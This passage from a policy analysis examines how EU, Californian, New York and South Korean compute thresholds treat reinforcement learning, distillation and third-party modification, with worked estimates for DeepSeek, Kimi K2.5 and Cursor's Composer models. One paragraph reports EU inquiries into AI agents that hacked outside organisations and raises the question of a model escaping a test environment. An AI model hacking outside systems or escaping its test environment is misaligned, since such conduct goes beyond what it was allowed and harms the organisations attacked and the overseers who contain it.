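A sensible reason for excluding parent models is that a small model distilled from a very large one would otherwise be assigned all of the large model's compute, even if it had acquired only a fraction of its abilities. This reason is much weaker when a developer trains the parents only as a step towards the model it releases. The guidelines' general rule is that all compute contributing to the model's capabilities counts, which favours including the parents' compute. The Commission could rely on that rule if a developer seemed to be using distillation to stay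 under the threshold.

### Estimates, notification and later training

A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. Under the guidelines, the developer should estimate cumulative compute before the large pretraining run starts, on the ground that developers allocate compute in advance. The estimate should therefore include the RL planned for months later. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the two-week period starts then. Otherwise, the developer must keep monitoring its actual and expected compute during training and "throughout the model's entire lifecycle".

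Developers can plan compute more easily for pretraining than for RL, because they can extend an RL run for as long as the model keeps improving. Before pretraining, a developer could hardly have predicted the increase in RL between Composer 1 and 1.5, so for a model near the threshold, later monitoring matters more than the first estimate.

The estimate must be accurate, in the developer's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. A model reported at 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have a true total of up to 1.04 × 10^25, and one reported at 1.4 × 10^25 could be just below the threshold. Under the guidelines, notifications should still give the figure to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain the method and its approximations. The margin is meant for measurement uncertainty and doesn't permit a developer to leave out an RL stage it knows about, even one that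 is only a fifth of the total.

Under the Commission's definition, a model starts with the large pretraining run and includes everything the same developer later does to it, before or after release. A developer that spends two years adding RL to one base model therefore has a single model with a growing compute total, even if it sells the versions under different names.

This also affects deadlines. Developers of models released in the EU before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply with the Act, and the guidelines apply the later deadline throughout a model's lifecycle. If Kourabi and Patel are right that the GPT-5 series shares its base with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, OpenAI could argue that GPT-5 legally counts as a model released before the cutoff and has until August 2027 to comply, although RL has made it far more capable.

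It is unclear how to count training done after a model's release. Recital 111 refers to work done before deployment, while the guidelines require monitoring throughout the model's life. Treating every version as a new deployment would reconcile the two texts, since a developer can finish training each update before releasing it, as Cursor does with its frequent updates. A developer could instead argue that the count stopped at the first release, but that reading would let it release a model early and do most of its RL afterwards without adding to the total.

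### Which models RL can move across a threshold

Counting RL changes a model's status only if pretraining ends below the threshold and RL makes up the difference. If RL uses r times as much compute as pretraining, the total is (1 + r) times the pretraining compute. Counting RL therefore affects models whose pretraining compute lies between the threshold divided by (1 + r) and the threshold.

| RL compute relative to pretraining | Pretraining compute at which RL takes a model past 10^25 | The same for 10^26 |
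|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 × 10^24 to 10^25 | 9.9 × 10^25 to 10^26 |
| 10% | 9.1 × 10^24 to 10^25 | 9.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 |
| 100% | 5 × 10^24 to 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 to 10^26 |
| 300% | 2.5 × 10^24 to 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 to 10^26 |

When post-training used 1% as much compute as pretraining, counting it moved hardly any models over a threshold. When the two use equal amounts, counting post-training moves a model over the threshold if its pretraining compute was at least half the threshold but still below it.

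DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, is well outside the band for the amount of RL it received. Its pretraining took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 6.7 × 10^24 short of the EU threshold. By Epoch AI's original estimate of R1's RL compute, closing that gap would take about eleven such runs. DeepSeek's later figures make R1-Zero's run much smaller, so closing the gap would take more than 90 runs of that size. RL turned V3 into a leading reasoning model, but its total compute remained at about a third of the EU threshold.

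DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining, by contrast, ended only about 3% below the EU threshold, so its status could depend on whether DeepSeek must count the specialists' RL. Kimi K2.5, at about 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP, would need RL equal to about 70% of its earlier training to reach the threshold. Cursor's work on Composer 2 added well over 70% if Cursor's percentages refer to FLOP, though a separate EU test determines whether Cursor takes on Moonshot's role as the responsible company.

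A model pretrained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP reaches the 10^26 threshold only if RL adds another 4 × 10^25, two-thirds as much compute as pretraining used. Grok 4's reported ratio of RL to pretraining compute would be high enough, but the ratios that Kourabi and Patel estimate for Google and Alibaba would be far too low. The largest models pass 10^26 in pretraining alone, so they exceed the threshold whether or not RL counts.

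Counting RL in full therefore helps cover developers who use a lot of compute for it, but does little about a model that gains a lot from a small RL run. The EU can deal with such a model more easily than the other jurisdictions, because it can also classify a model as posing systemic risk on grounds other than compute.

### EU classification without the compute threshold

Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, regardless of how much compute its training used. The Act defines these as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Commission does not treat this as a fixed level, so the standard rises as the leading models improve. A model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP qualifies if RL has made it as capable as the most advanced models. Its developer's duties begin as soon as it meets that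 standard.

It is unclear whether a developer would notify the European Commission of a highly capable model trained with little compute. The notification rule, *Article 52*, requires a developer to notify when its model meets the condition on high-impact capabilities. But the Commission's guidelines recognise only compute thresholds as triggers for notification until the Commission adopts further indicators. The developer could therefore conclude that it has all the duties that apply to a systemic-risk model except notification. There is also no official benchmark score that would show the developer that its model has reached the required level of capability.

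The Commission can close that gap by designating a model, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, training compute, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and access to tools, and its number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A popular coding agent trained mainly by RL could meet several of these criteria with training compute far below 10^25.

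The duties of a designated model's developer start when the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months the developer can ask for a reassessment, but it must give new reasons. The Commission can also designate a model whose developer should have notified it but did not. The duties then date back to when the model met the condition, and the developer may be fined.

Designation depends on someone noticing the model, and it comes after release. It suits a model whose capabilities have become obvious in use, but it cannot replace an automatic trigger that applies before release. A commenter quoted in an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons said that many models now probably exceed the threshold, while DeepSeek has shown that developers can reach frontier capabilities with less compute. The commenter proposed adjusting the threshold, adding capability benchmarks and using designation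 where needed.

#### Rebutting the presumption

The presumption can also apply to a model that is no longer near the frontier. With its notification, the developer may argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission asks for actual or forecast benchmark results and strongly advises adding details such as the model's size, training methods and expected use of tools. It also considers how far the compute total exceeds 10^25.

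This should become easier for a model just above the threshold as the leading models move further past it. But a developer cannot succeed by pointing to its safeguards, because if the model has high-impact capabilities, the Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing the risk, not as evidence that there is none.

The duties continue while the Commission considers the case. If it accepts the developer's arguments, the duties end from that point, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially. RL makes such a change likely, because the Commission could accept a forecast based on the base model's scores before a long RL run, and that forecast could be badly out of date afterwards even if the run added little compute.

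### The EU position in late 2026

The duties on developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can request information and access to a model, require changes, order a developer to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred first step, with formal powers in reserve. The Commission held such talks and received information from developers during the year before enforcement began.

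The scientific panel, whose alerts can lead to designation, was slower to start. The panel's 60 experts had only recently held their first meeting when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), so for most of the Act's first year this route to designation was available mainly in theory.

The threshold has stayed the same. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, but it changed no articles between 50 and 56, so those on classification, notification and the duties of developers are unchanged. It delayed rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, but not for general-purpose models.

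Article 51(3) allows the Commission to adjust the threshold, or add benchmarks and indicators, without new legislation. It would do this through a delegated act, which the Parliament and Council can block but do not have to pass. The Commission does not appear to have changed the threshold. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed 10^25 as the figure in force in September 2026, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated on October 21, 2026, lists no change either. The Commission also has not announced that it has designated any model under Annex XIII.

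The Commission's first enforcement steps had little to do with counting compute. In August 2026 it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, after hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) called the requests the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). One open question was whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment. No public decision has yet settled how the Commission will apply its list of counted compute to an RL run.

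### The revoked US order and the state laws that followed

The American threshold of 10^26 began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies to give the federal government information about models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", including the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. The order did not specify which stages of training to count and had no rule for companies that started from someone else's base model. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, before these omissions had caused much trouble.

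Unlike the EU Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) names RL in its own text. The law, which has applied since January 1, 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies" to an earlier foundation model.

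The statute has nothing like the Commission's list. "Computing for" RL would naturally include generating the rollouts, but the statute does not address discarded rollouts, reward models or distillation. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and then runs RL at the standard 8P per token, using 4.4 × 10^25. The total is 1.04 × 10^26, just above the threshold. If the developer counts only parameter updates, RL contributes 3.3 × 10^25 and the total falls to 9.3 × 10^25. Counting the rollouts fits the wording better, but this developer would have a reason to leave them out.

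SB 53 is also unclear about compute that another company used to train the base model. The definition of a frontier model includes the original training run, which suggests that the base model's compute counts no matter who trained it. But the duties fall on a "frontier developer", someone who trains a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. If a company applies 4 × 10^25 FLOP of RL to an open base model that another company pretrained with 7 × 10^25, the resulting model has a total of 1.1 × 10^26 and is a frontier model. On a literal reading, neither company is a frontier developer, because neither has used more than 10^26 FLOP. A court could avoid this result by attributing the base model's compute to the company that finished the model, but the text does not clearly require this.

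Crossing SB 53's compute threshold has limited consequences for a small company. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only developers whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law doesn't let the state designate a model trained with less compute as a frontier model because it is dangerous or capable. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions each year and recommend changes, but it cannot change the threshold itself.

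New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, so a developer could not avoid the law by copying a large model's abilities into a small one. Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it.

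The amendments brought New York's Act close to California's law, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations and revenue test of $500 million for the main duties. New York requires safety incidents to be reported within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. The amended Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Because it defines frontier models and developers much as California does, it leaves the same uncertainty about how to treat a base model that someone else trained.

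Federal pre-emption could remove both state laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked officials to draft legislation to override them. The order did not repeal or suspend either law, which would take an Act of Congress or a successful court challenge. Biden's order is no longer in force, so pre-emption without a federal replacement would leave the United States with no general duty triggered by training compute.

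### South Korea's decree

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. It places safety duties on companies responsible for AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches 10^26 FLOP, a threshold set by presidential decree. These companies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and maintain a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents.

Under the decree, these duties apply only if a system that reaches the compute threshold also uses the most advanced AI technology and poses risks that could broadly and seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. The EU instead requires a developer above its threshold to prove that its model is an exception. A model that reaches 10^26 only because of an inefficient RL run could therefore stay outside the South Korean rules if it is not among the most advanced, but a highly capable model below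 10^26 also stays outside them.

Neither the Act nor the decree's threshold mentions RL. "Cumulative" training compute most naturally includes RL as well as pretraining and fine-tuning, but the wording does not settle whether generation counts. The threshold applies to the system's total compute, not one company's share, so a company that builds on another's base model would probably have to include the compute used to train it. The gap in California's wording is therefore less likely to arise in Korea. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines. Because the threshold is in a decree, the government can change it without asking the National Assembly to amend the Act.

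| Rule | Threshold | Does RL count? | Does another company's base compute count? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Yes, including generation, under the guidelines | Included in the model's total, with a separate test for companies that modify a model | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Yes, named in the statute | Included in the model's total, but unclear for the developer's duties | In effect since January 2026 |
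| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Yes, on California's approach | Same uncertainty as in California | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act and decree | 10^26, plus two other conditions | Probably, as cumulative training compute | Probably | In effect since January 2026, with a grace period for fines |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Not specified | Not specified | Revoked in January 2025 |

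None of these thresholds counts the compute a finished model uses to answer requests. Ansari makes this point about the EU Act and the revoked US order, and the Californian and Korean definitions are also limited to training. This boundary is odd for RL. The EU counts the operations a model uses to write a long chain of reasoning during training, even if the developer throws the text away, but not the operations the released model uses to write the same reasoning for a customer.

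## The EU's one-third test for companies that modify a model

The EU's AI Act makes the provider of a general-purpose model responsible for it. The provider is usually the company that developed the model and put it on the market. The Act does not specify who is responsible after a second company has trained the model further. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the second company, or downstream modifier, becomes the provider of the modified model only if its work leads to "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". Paragraph 60 of the guidelines treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute for the modification as an indicator of such a change.

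For a base model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the one-third threshold is 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding that much brings the total to 8 × 10^24 FLOP, so a modifier crosses the threshold once it has contributed more than a quarter of the finished model's total training compute.

If the model does not pose systemic risk, a modifier that becomes a provider has duties only for its own changes. It must document the modification, adopt a copyright policy for the data it added and publish a summary of that data. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there. The documentation and representative duties do not apply if it releases the model under a genuinely open licence.

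The duties are heavier if the base model already counts as posing systemic risk, because the Commission then presumes that the modified model does too. The modifier must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect the model against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. A modifier can also take on these duties when the base model was below 10^25 FLOP, because the modified model's cumulative compute includes the compute used to train the base model.

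Below the one-third threshold, the modifier has none of these duties, and the guidelines do not state who is responsible for its changes. The Commission's reasoning suggests that the original developer is. It argues that this developer cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above one-third will change the systemic risk, which implies that it should foresee the effects of smaller ones. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) calls the division of responsibility "not always clear" and suggests ways to settle it by contract. A contract is harder to arrange when the modifier has downloaded an open model.

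### When the base model's compute is unknown

A company that modifies a model may not know how much compute the original developer used to train it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must record their computational resources in the documentation they keep for regulators, but the FAQ does not list this among the information they must give to companies building on the model.

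If the modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, paragraph 61 substitutes a fixed threshold. For a base model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For any other base model, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, because the Commission generally regards models above 10^23 FLOP as general-purpose.

Both fallbacks are calculated as if the base model had only just reached the relevant threshold, so they are usually much stricter than the test based on its actual training compute. For a base model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the actual cutoff is 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A modifier that cannot find out the base model's compute faces a cutoff 90 times lower.

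DeepSeek-R1 shows how far apart the two lines can be. (The guidelines contain no worked examples of the test, so this calculation and those in the cases below are unofficial.) Suppose that an outside company, and not DeepSeek, had run R1's RL on DeepSeek-V3. On Epoch AI's original estimate, the run used 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, or 18% of V3's pretraining compute, which is well under a third. With V3's compute unknown, the same run would have exceeded the fallback about 18 times over. (The two 18s are a coincidence.)

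DeepSeek's later figures strengthen the first result but cast doubt on the second. They imply that R1-Zero's RL used 0.5% to 2.2% as much compute as pretraining, which is between about half and twice the fallback threshold. The company's status under the fallback would then depend on its chip utilisation.

The fallback would not have applied, because DeepSeek published V3's active parameters and token count. Anyone who downloads an open model can work out its parameters, which leaves only the token count to estimate. With a closed model that customers fine-tune through the developer's servers, both numbers may be secret. But the developer keeps control of the weights, which the Commission says may be an important factor in deciding who is modifying the model. The fallback therefore matters mainly for open models whose developers do not disclose their token counts. An estimate of the token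 count can easily be off by more than the guidelines' 30% margin.

### The reason for a relative test

The Commission chose a fraction over a fixed number so that the test would treat large and small models alike. It reasons in paragraph 63 that training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of data, and that a modification typically means training on additional data. Training on the same additional data takes ten times as much compute on a model with ten times the parameters. A company modifying a large model would therefore reach a fixed threshold with less additional data than a company modifying a small one.

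The argument works well for continued pretraining. If the original developer trained a model with P parameters on D tokens and the modifier adds d tokens, the ratio is

6Pd / 6PD = d / D

The model's size cancels out, so a modifier exceeds the one-third threshold when it trains the model on more than a third as much data as the original developer used.

Size cancels out for RL as well. At the standard 8P per rollout token, the ratio for T tokens of rollouts is

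8PT / 6PD = 4T / 3D

An RL run reaches the one-third threshold when it generates a quarter as many tokens as the model was pretrained on. For DeepSeek-V3, which was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, that would be 3.7 trillion. The RL run that produced R1-Zero generated at most 0.21 trillion.

However, T does not measure added data in the Commission's sense, because the model writes the rollouts itself. Their total length depends on the number of tasks, the number of attempts at each task and the length of each attempt. A developer that raises the attempts per task from 8 to 64 uses eight times as much compute without adding any new tasks.

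Khatri and colleagues found that the amount of RL needed for a given improvement also depends on how good the base model is. A company that runs RL efficiently on a strong base model can therefore change it a great deal while staying far below one-third, while a company that runs RL inefficiently on a weak one can cross the threshold and become a provider even if the model improves little.

Whether a company becomes a provider also depends on how long the original developer pretrained the base model. Suppose two companies each do an RL run with 2 trillion tokens of rollouts on base models with the same number of parameters, one pretrained on 5 trillion tokens and the other on 30 trillion. The run takes compute equal to 53% of the first model's pretraining compute and 9% of the second's, so only the company modifying the first model becomes a provider. Continued pretraining has the same problem,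 because the Commission's argument covers differences in parameters but not in the base model's training data.

The Commission also expects a modification above the threshold to have used a lot of data, which in its view justifies requiring the copyright policy and the public summary of training data. This expectation fits continued pretraining better than RL. An RL run could cross the threshold with a few thousand tasks and trillions of tokens of the model's own text, and its data summary would be very short.

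### Two definitions of training compute

Paragraph 115 defines training compute in two ways. When a model has systemic risk, or a company is checking whether it does, the term means cumulative training compute, which includes the generation of private rollouts. For any other model, it means only the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". A company modifying a base model without systemic risk would therefore use the narrower definition for the one-third test, then the wider one to check the modified model against the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

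It is unclear whether generating rollouts contributes "directly" to parameter updates, but the structure of the annex suggests that it does not. The Commission treats compute that contributes directly to updates as one part of the cumulative total and adds a separate rule for generating synthetic data. If "directly" already covered generation, the separate rule would be unnecessary for RL.

However, the Commission seems to have written that rule for a process in which a developer generates a dataset, selects the best samples and then trains on them. In RL, generation is instead a step in the training loop, and the program calculates each update from rollouts the model has just produced. This is a reasonable argument for counting the rollouts the program uses, but a weaker one for counting those it discards, which produce no update.

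In a simple RL run that uses every rollout once, counting only parameter updates leaves out a quarter of the compute. The updates then reach a third of the base model's compute when the whole run has used 44% as much compute as the base model. If the program discards three-quarters of the generated tokens, updates account for 43% of the run's compute, and they don't reach a third until the whole run has used 78%.

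Whether the original model poses systemic risk therefore affects how a company measures the compute it used to modify that model. Suppose a company runs simple RL equal to 40% of the original model's compute, or 30% without rollouts. If the original model poses systemic risk, the rollouts count and the company becomes a provider. If it does not and rollouts are excluded, the company is below the one-third threshold and does not become a provider.

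### Composer 2

Cursor's Composer 2 is the clearest public example of a modification above the one-third threshold. Training its base model, Kimi K2.5, took an estimated 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP, based on Moonshot's token counts, so the threshold is about 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

Lee Robinson of Cursor said about a quarter of the "compute spent on the final model" went into the base model (quoted in Digital Applied, 2026). If he meant FLOP, Cursor used about three times as much compute as was used to train the base model, or about nine times the test's threshold. The total would then be about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the 10^25 presumption would apply too.

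If he meant chip-hours, the answer depends on how many operations each company got per chip-hour. If the chips were equally fast and all of Cursor's work was RL, at 10% utilisation compared with 30% for Moonshot's pretraining, Cursor's three chip-hours for each one of Moonshot's would yield as many operations as the pretraining did. With Epoch AI's most extreme assumptions, 5% for RL and 35% for pretraining, they would yield 43% as many.

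| Reading of Cursor's share | Cursor's compute relative to the base | Total | Above one-third? | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 300% | 2.3 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| Chip-hours, a third of them continued pretraining, RL at 10% and pretraining at 30% utilisation | 167% | 1.6 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| Chip-hours, all RL, same utilisation | 100% | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| Chip-hours, all RL at 5% and pretraining at 35% utilisation | 43% | 8.4 × 10^24 | Yes | No |

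The last row's assumptions are unlikely, because some of Cursor's compute went into continued pretraining, which uses chips more efficiently than RL, and Cursor's newer chips perform more operations per hour. Even under those assumptions, Cursor falls below one-third only if the compute for generating rollouts is also excluded, and then only to 32%. The 10^25 result is less certain, because it no longer holds if an hour of Cursor's work involves less than about a quarter as many operations as an hour of Moonshot's. Composer 2.5, for which Cursor puts its share at 85%, would exceed both thresholds even under the last row's assumptions.

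So the indicative criterion makes Cursor a provider if it offers Composer 2 in the EU. Cursor could argue that Composer 2 is not a general-purpose model, since its technical report describes a model specialised entirely in coding. In an early draft of the guidelines, the Commission gave a model trained only on code as an example that might fall outside the definition. The final version drops that example and treats code as a form of text. Composer 2 also began as a general model, so Cursor would probably need evidence that its training had removed most of the model's other abilities.

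Cursor could also accept that it is a provider and contest the systemic-risk classification by arguing that Composer 2 is less capable than the most advanced models. Cursor's own *Composer 2 Technical Report* would not help that argument, because it calls the model "frontier-level" for coding and describes its scores on two public tests for coding agents, 61.7 on Terminal-Bench and 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, as comparable to those of state-of-the-art systems.

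The test would not apply if Cursor had been acting on Moonshot's behalf. But Cursor looks like a separate company modifying someone else's model, because it trained the model for its own product and sells it under its own name. Moonshot's post, which Willison reproduces, does describe Cursor's access to Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI as part of "an authorized commercial partnership". Neither Cursor nor the Commission appears to have said publicly whether Cursor is a provider under the Act.

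### Modifications that stay under the line

A company can take a model past 10^25 FLOP without becoming its provider under the compute criterion. This is possible when training the base model used between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, because adding a third to 7.5 × 10^24 gives exactly 10^25. Suppose one company pretrains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^24 of RL, or 31%. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, above the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The second company added less than one-third, and the first company's own model is still at 8 × 10^24, so neither counts as the modified model's provider under the compute criteria.

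DeepSeek-V4-Pro is in this range, with pretraining compute of about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If DeepSeek's own post-training left it below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, an outside company could pass the threshold by adding just over 3% more compute, and could add almost a third in total without becoming the provider.

The range is wider if rollouts don't count towards the one-third test. It starts at 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP with simple RL, and at 5.6 × 10^24 if three-quarters of the generated tokens are discarded. The lower figure is low enough to include Kimi K2.5. A company could run RL on that model equal to 75% of its original training compute, bringing the total to just over 10^25. The parameter updates would equal only 32% of the original training compute, which is below the one-third threshold.

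The original developer has no such allowance, because under paragraph 22 its later training is part of the same model's lifecycle, even if a contractor does the work on its behalf. If the developer of the 8 × 10^24 FLOP model had run the same RL itself, it would have had to notify the Commission, even though the amount of training and the resulting model would have been identical.

Several modifiers in a row can add even more compute. If three companies each take the previous company's model and add 30% to its compute, the total grows by a factor of 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3, or about 2.2, although no company has crossed the one-third threshold. A model that starts at 5 × 10^24 FLOP reaches 6.5 × 10^24, then 8.45 × 10^24 and finally 1.1 × 10^25.

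This assumes that the "original model" in paragraph 60 is the one each company received. If it always means the first model in the chain, the second company's addition is 39% of the original model's compute, which makes that company a provider. Even then, three companies could each add 30% of the first model's compute and almost double the total. The guidelines do not cover such chains or specify whether one company's successive rounds of training count as a single modification, though counting them as one is the more natural reading.

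### An indicative number

The Commission could still act despite these gaps, because the one-third figure is only indicative. The underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could find that RL using 31% of the base model's training compute, or even 2%, had done so, and treat the modifier as the model's provider. It could then apply the 10^25 presumption or, for a model with less compute, rely on the model's capabilities. R1 would be a good candidate for this treatment if an outside company had trained it, since a small amount of RL turned V3 into a leading reasoning model.

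The European Commission has encouraged companies to rely on the one-third figure. In its *General FAQ*, it tells them that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", which it identifies as using more than a third of the original compute. It presents this as a way to spare the vast majority of developers. A company that relied on a calculation of 31% could fairly complain if the Commission later treated it as a provider. The Commission might also not find out about the modification, because a company that isn't a provider has no duty to notify it.

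A later FAQ from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may leave more room for judgement. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that, under the FAQ, responsibility can shift with the level of modification and with operational control over the resulting system.

The Commission also defends the test as forward-looking. In paragraph 64 it accepts that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, but expects the number to rise as modifiers use more compute. The forecast soon proved right. By February 2026, seven months after the Commission published the guidelines, Composer 1.5 had used more compute for post-training than its base model had for pretraining, according to Cursor. But this defense doesn't address companies that get a large gain from a small RL run, and better RL methods will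 reduce the compute needed for such gains.

The one-third test appears unchanged. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes the same 10^23 criterion as the 2025 text, although it dates the guidelines to April 2026 in one passage and July 2026 in another.

### The fixed thresholds in the 2025 draft

The Commission had considered a rule that would have closed the gap around 10^25. In April 2025 it opened a month-long consultation on an AI Office working paper, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*. The paper proposed fixed thresholds for modifiers and a rule that added the base model's compute to the modifier's.

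| Situation | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Base without systemic risk | Modifier is a provider above about 3 × 10^21 FLOP | Above a third of the base's compute |
| Base with systemic risk | Modifier is a provider above about 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Above a third of the base's compute |
| Base without systemic risk, combined total above 10^25 | Modifier is a provider with systemic-risk duties if it knows, or should know, the base's compute | Only if the modification exceeds a third of the base's compute |

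The AI Office's argument for using the combined total applies to the 8 × 10^24 example. The original model was below the threshold, so its developer would never have assessed it for systemic risk, and nobody would have examined the risks of the modified version. The guidelines' final section on modifiers omits the combined-total rule without explaining why.

The draft's lower threshold was much too strict. It was a third of 10^22 FLOP, the level then proposed for a general-purpose model. The $18,000 RL run that Together AI describes may have used twice that much, which would have made its developer a provider. The Commission later raised the level for a general-purpose model to 10^23, explaining that several of the models on which the lower figure was based were non-commercial research projects.

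Setting the threshold as a fraction of the base model's compute loosened the rule considerably for large base models. A company that adds 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to a base of 5 × 10^25 uses more compute than it took to train many of the models that the Act presumes to pose systemic risk. That is nearly five times the draft's threshold, but the company is not a provider under the final guidelines because it has added 30%, which is less than one third.

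The draft also applied similar thresholds to the original developer's own later training. RL above about 3 × 10^21 FLOP would have created a distinct model that needed its own documentation, so R1 would have counted separately from V3. Under the final guidelines, R1 and V3 count as one model. This removes paperwork and prevents a developer from restarting its compute count by giving a new version a new name.

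California's vetoed SB 1047 would also have used a fixed threshold. As Pistillo and Villalobos describe it, the bill would have covered a new model made by fine-tuning an already covered one with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. This compute threshold is close to a third of the bill's main threshold of 10^26 operations. But the fine-tuning rule applied only if the base model was already covered, so it too would have missed a base model that passed 10^26 through someone else's further training.

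### The evidence for a 15% line

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a lower cutoff for the United States, where the government would count fine-tuning towards the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's executive order only if it used more than 15% of the original training compute. They regarded smaller amounts as ordinary adaptation, and too common to track. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. Fine-tuning with 15% of the compute of a 10^26 model, by contrast, would cost around $15 million, which only large organisations could afford.

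The number comes from a scaling law for pretraining. In the data from the 2022 *Chinchilla* paper, a model's prediction error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.15. Random variation in the measured error is about 1%, so an improvement has to be about 2% before one can be 95% confident that it is real. Solving for the increase in compute that produces it gives

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

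or 14.4% more compute, which Pistillo and Villalobos round up to 15%.

This shows how much extra pretraining produces a detectable improvement, but not how much is needed for a change that matters. If the random variation were half as large, the same calculation would give about 7% extra pretraining. On the same curve, the Commission's one-third threshold corresponds to a 4% lower error, and the curve gives no reason to consider a 4% change more meaningful than a 2% change.

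The calculation has little bearing on RL, which trains a model to earn rewards rather than predict text. R1-Zero's RL used far less compute than either threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge in a footnote that small amounts of training can have large effects. They cite UL2R, a method that continues pretraining with a different mixture of prediction tasks and can drastically improve performance with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

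Lowering the EU's threshold to 15% would narrow the gap below 10^25 FLOP but not close it. The affected base models would start at 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 7.5 × 10^24, and would still include DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The proposal would also count fine-tuning compute "in the aggregate", which is more useful. If the Commission added up all the training since the original model, the second of the three companies adding 30% each would bring the total to 69%, above even the existing one-third threshold.

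## Proposals to change compute thresholds, and how totals could be checked

Suppose two companies start from the same open base model, which another developer pretrained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The first runs RL with 5 × 10^22 FLOP, about the amount used for R1-Zero, which adds 1% to the model's training compute. The second runs RL with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the estimate for Cursor's own training of Composer 2.5, which brings the total to 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Under the EU's current compute criteria, the second company becomes a provider with systemic-risk duties and the first has no duties, however capable its model is. Neither model reaches the 10^26 FLOP threshold used in California, New York and South Korea. The proposals for changing the thresholds differ mainly in which of these two runs they would cover.

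### How quickly a fixed number dates

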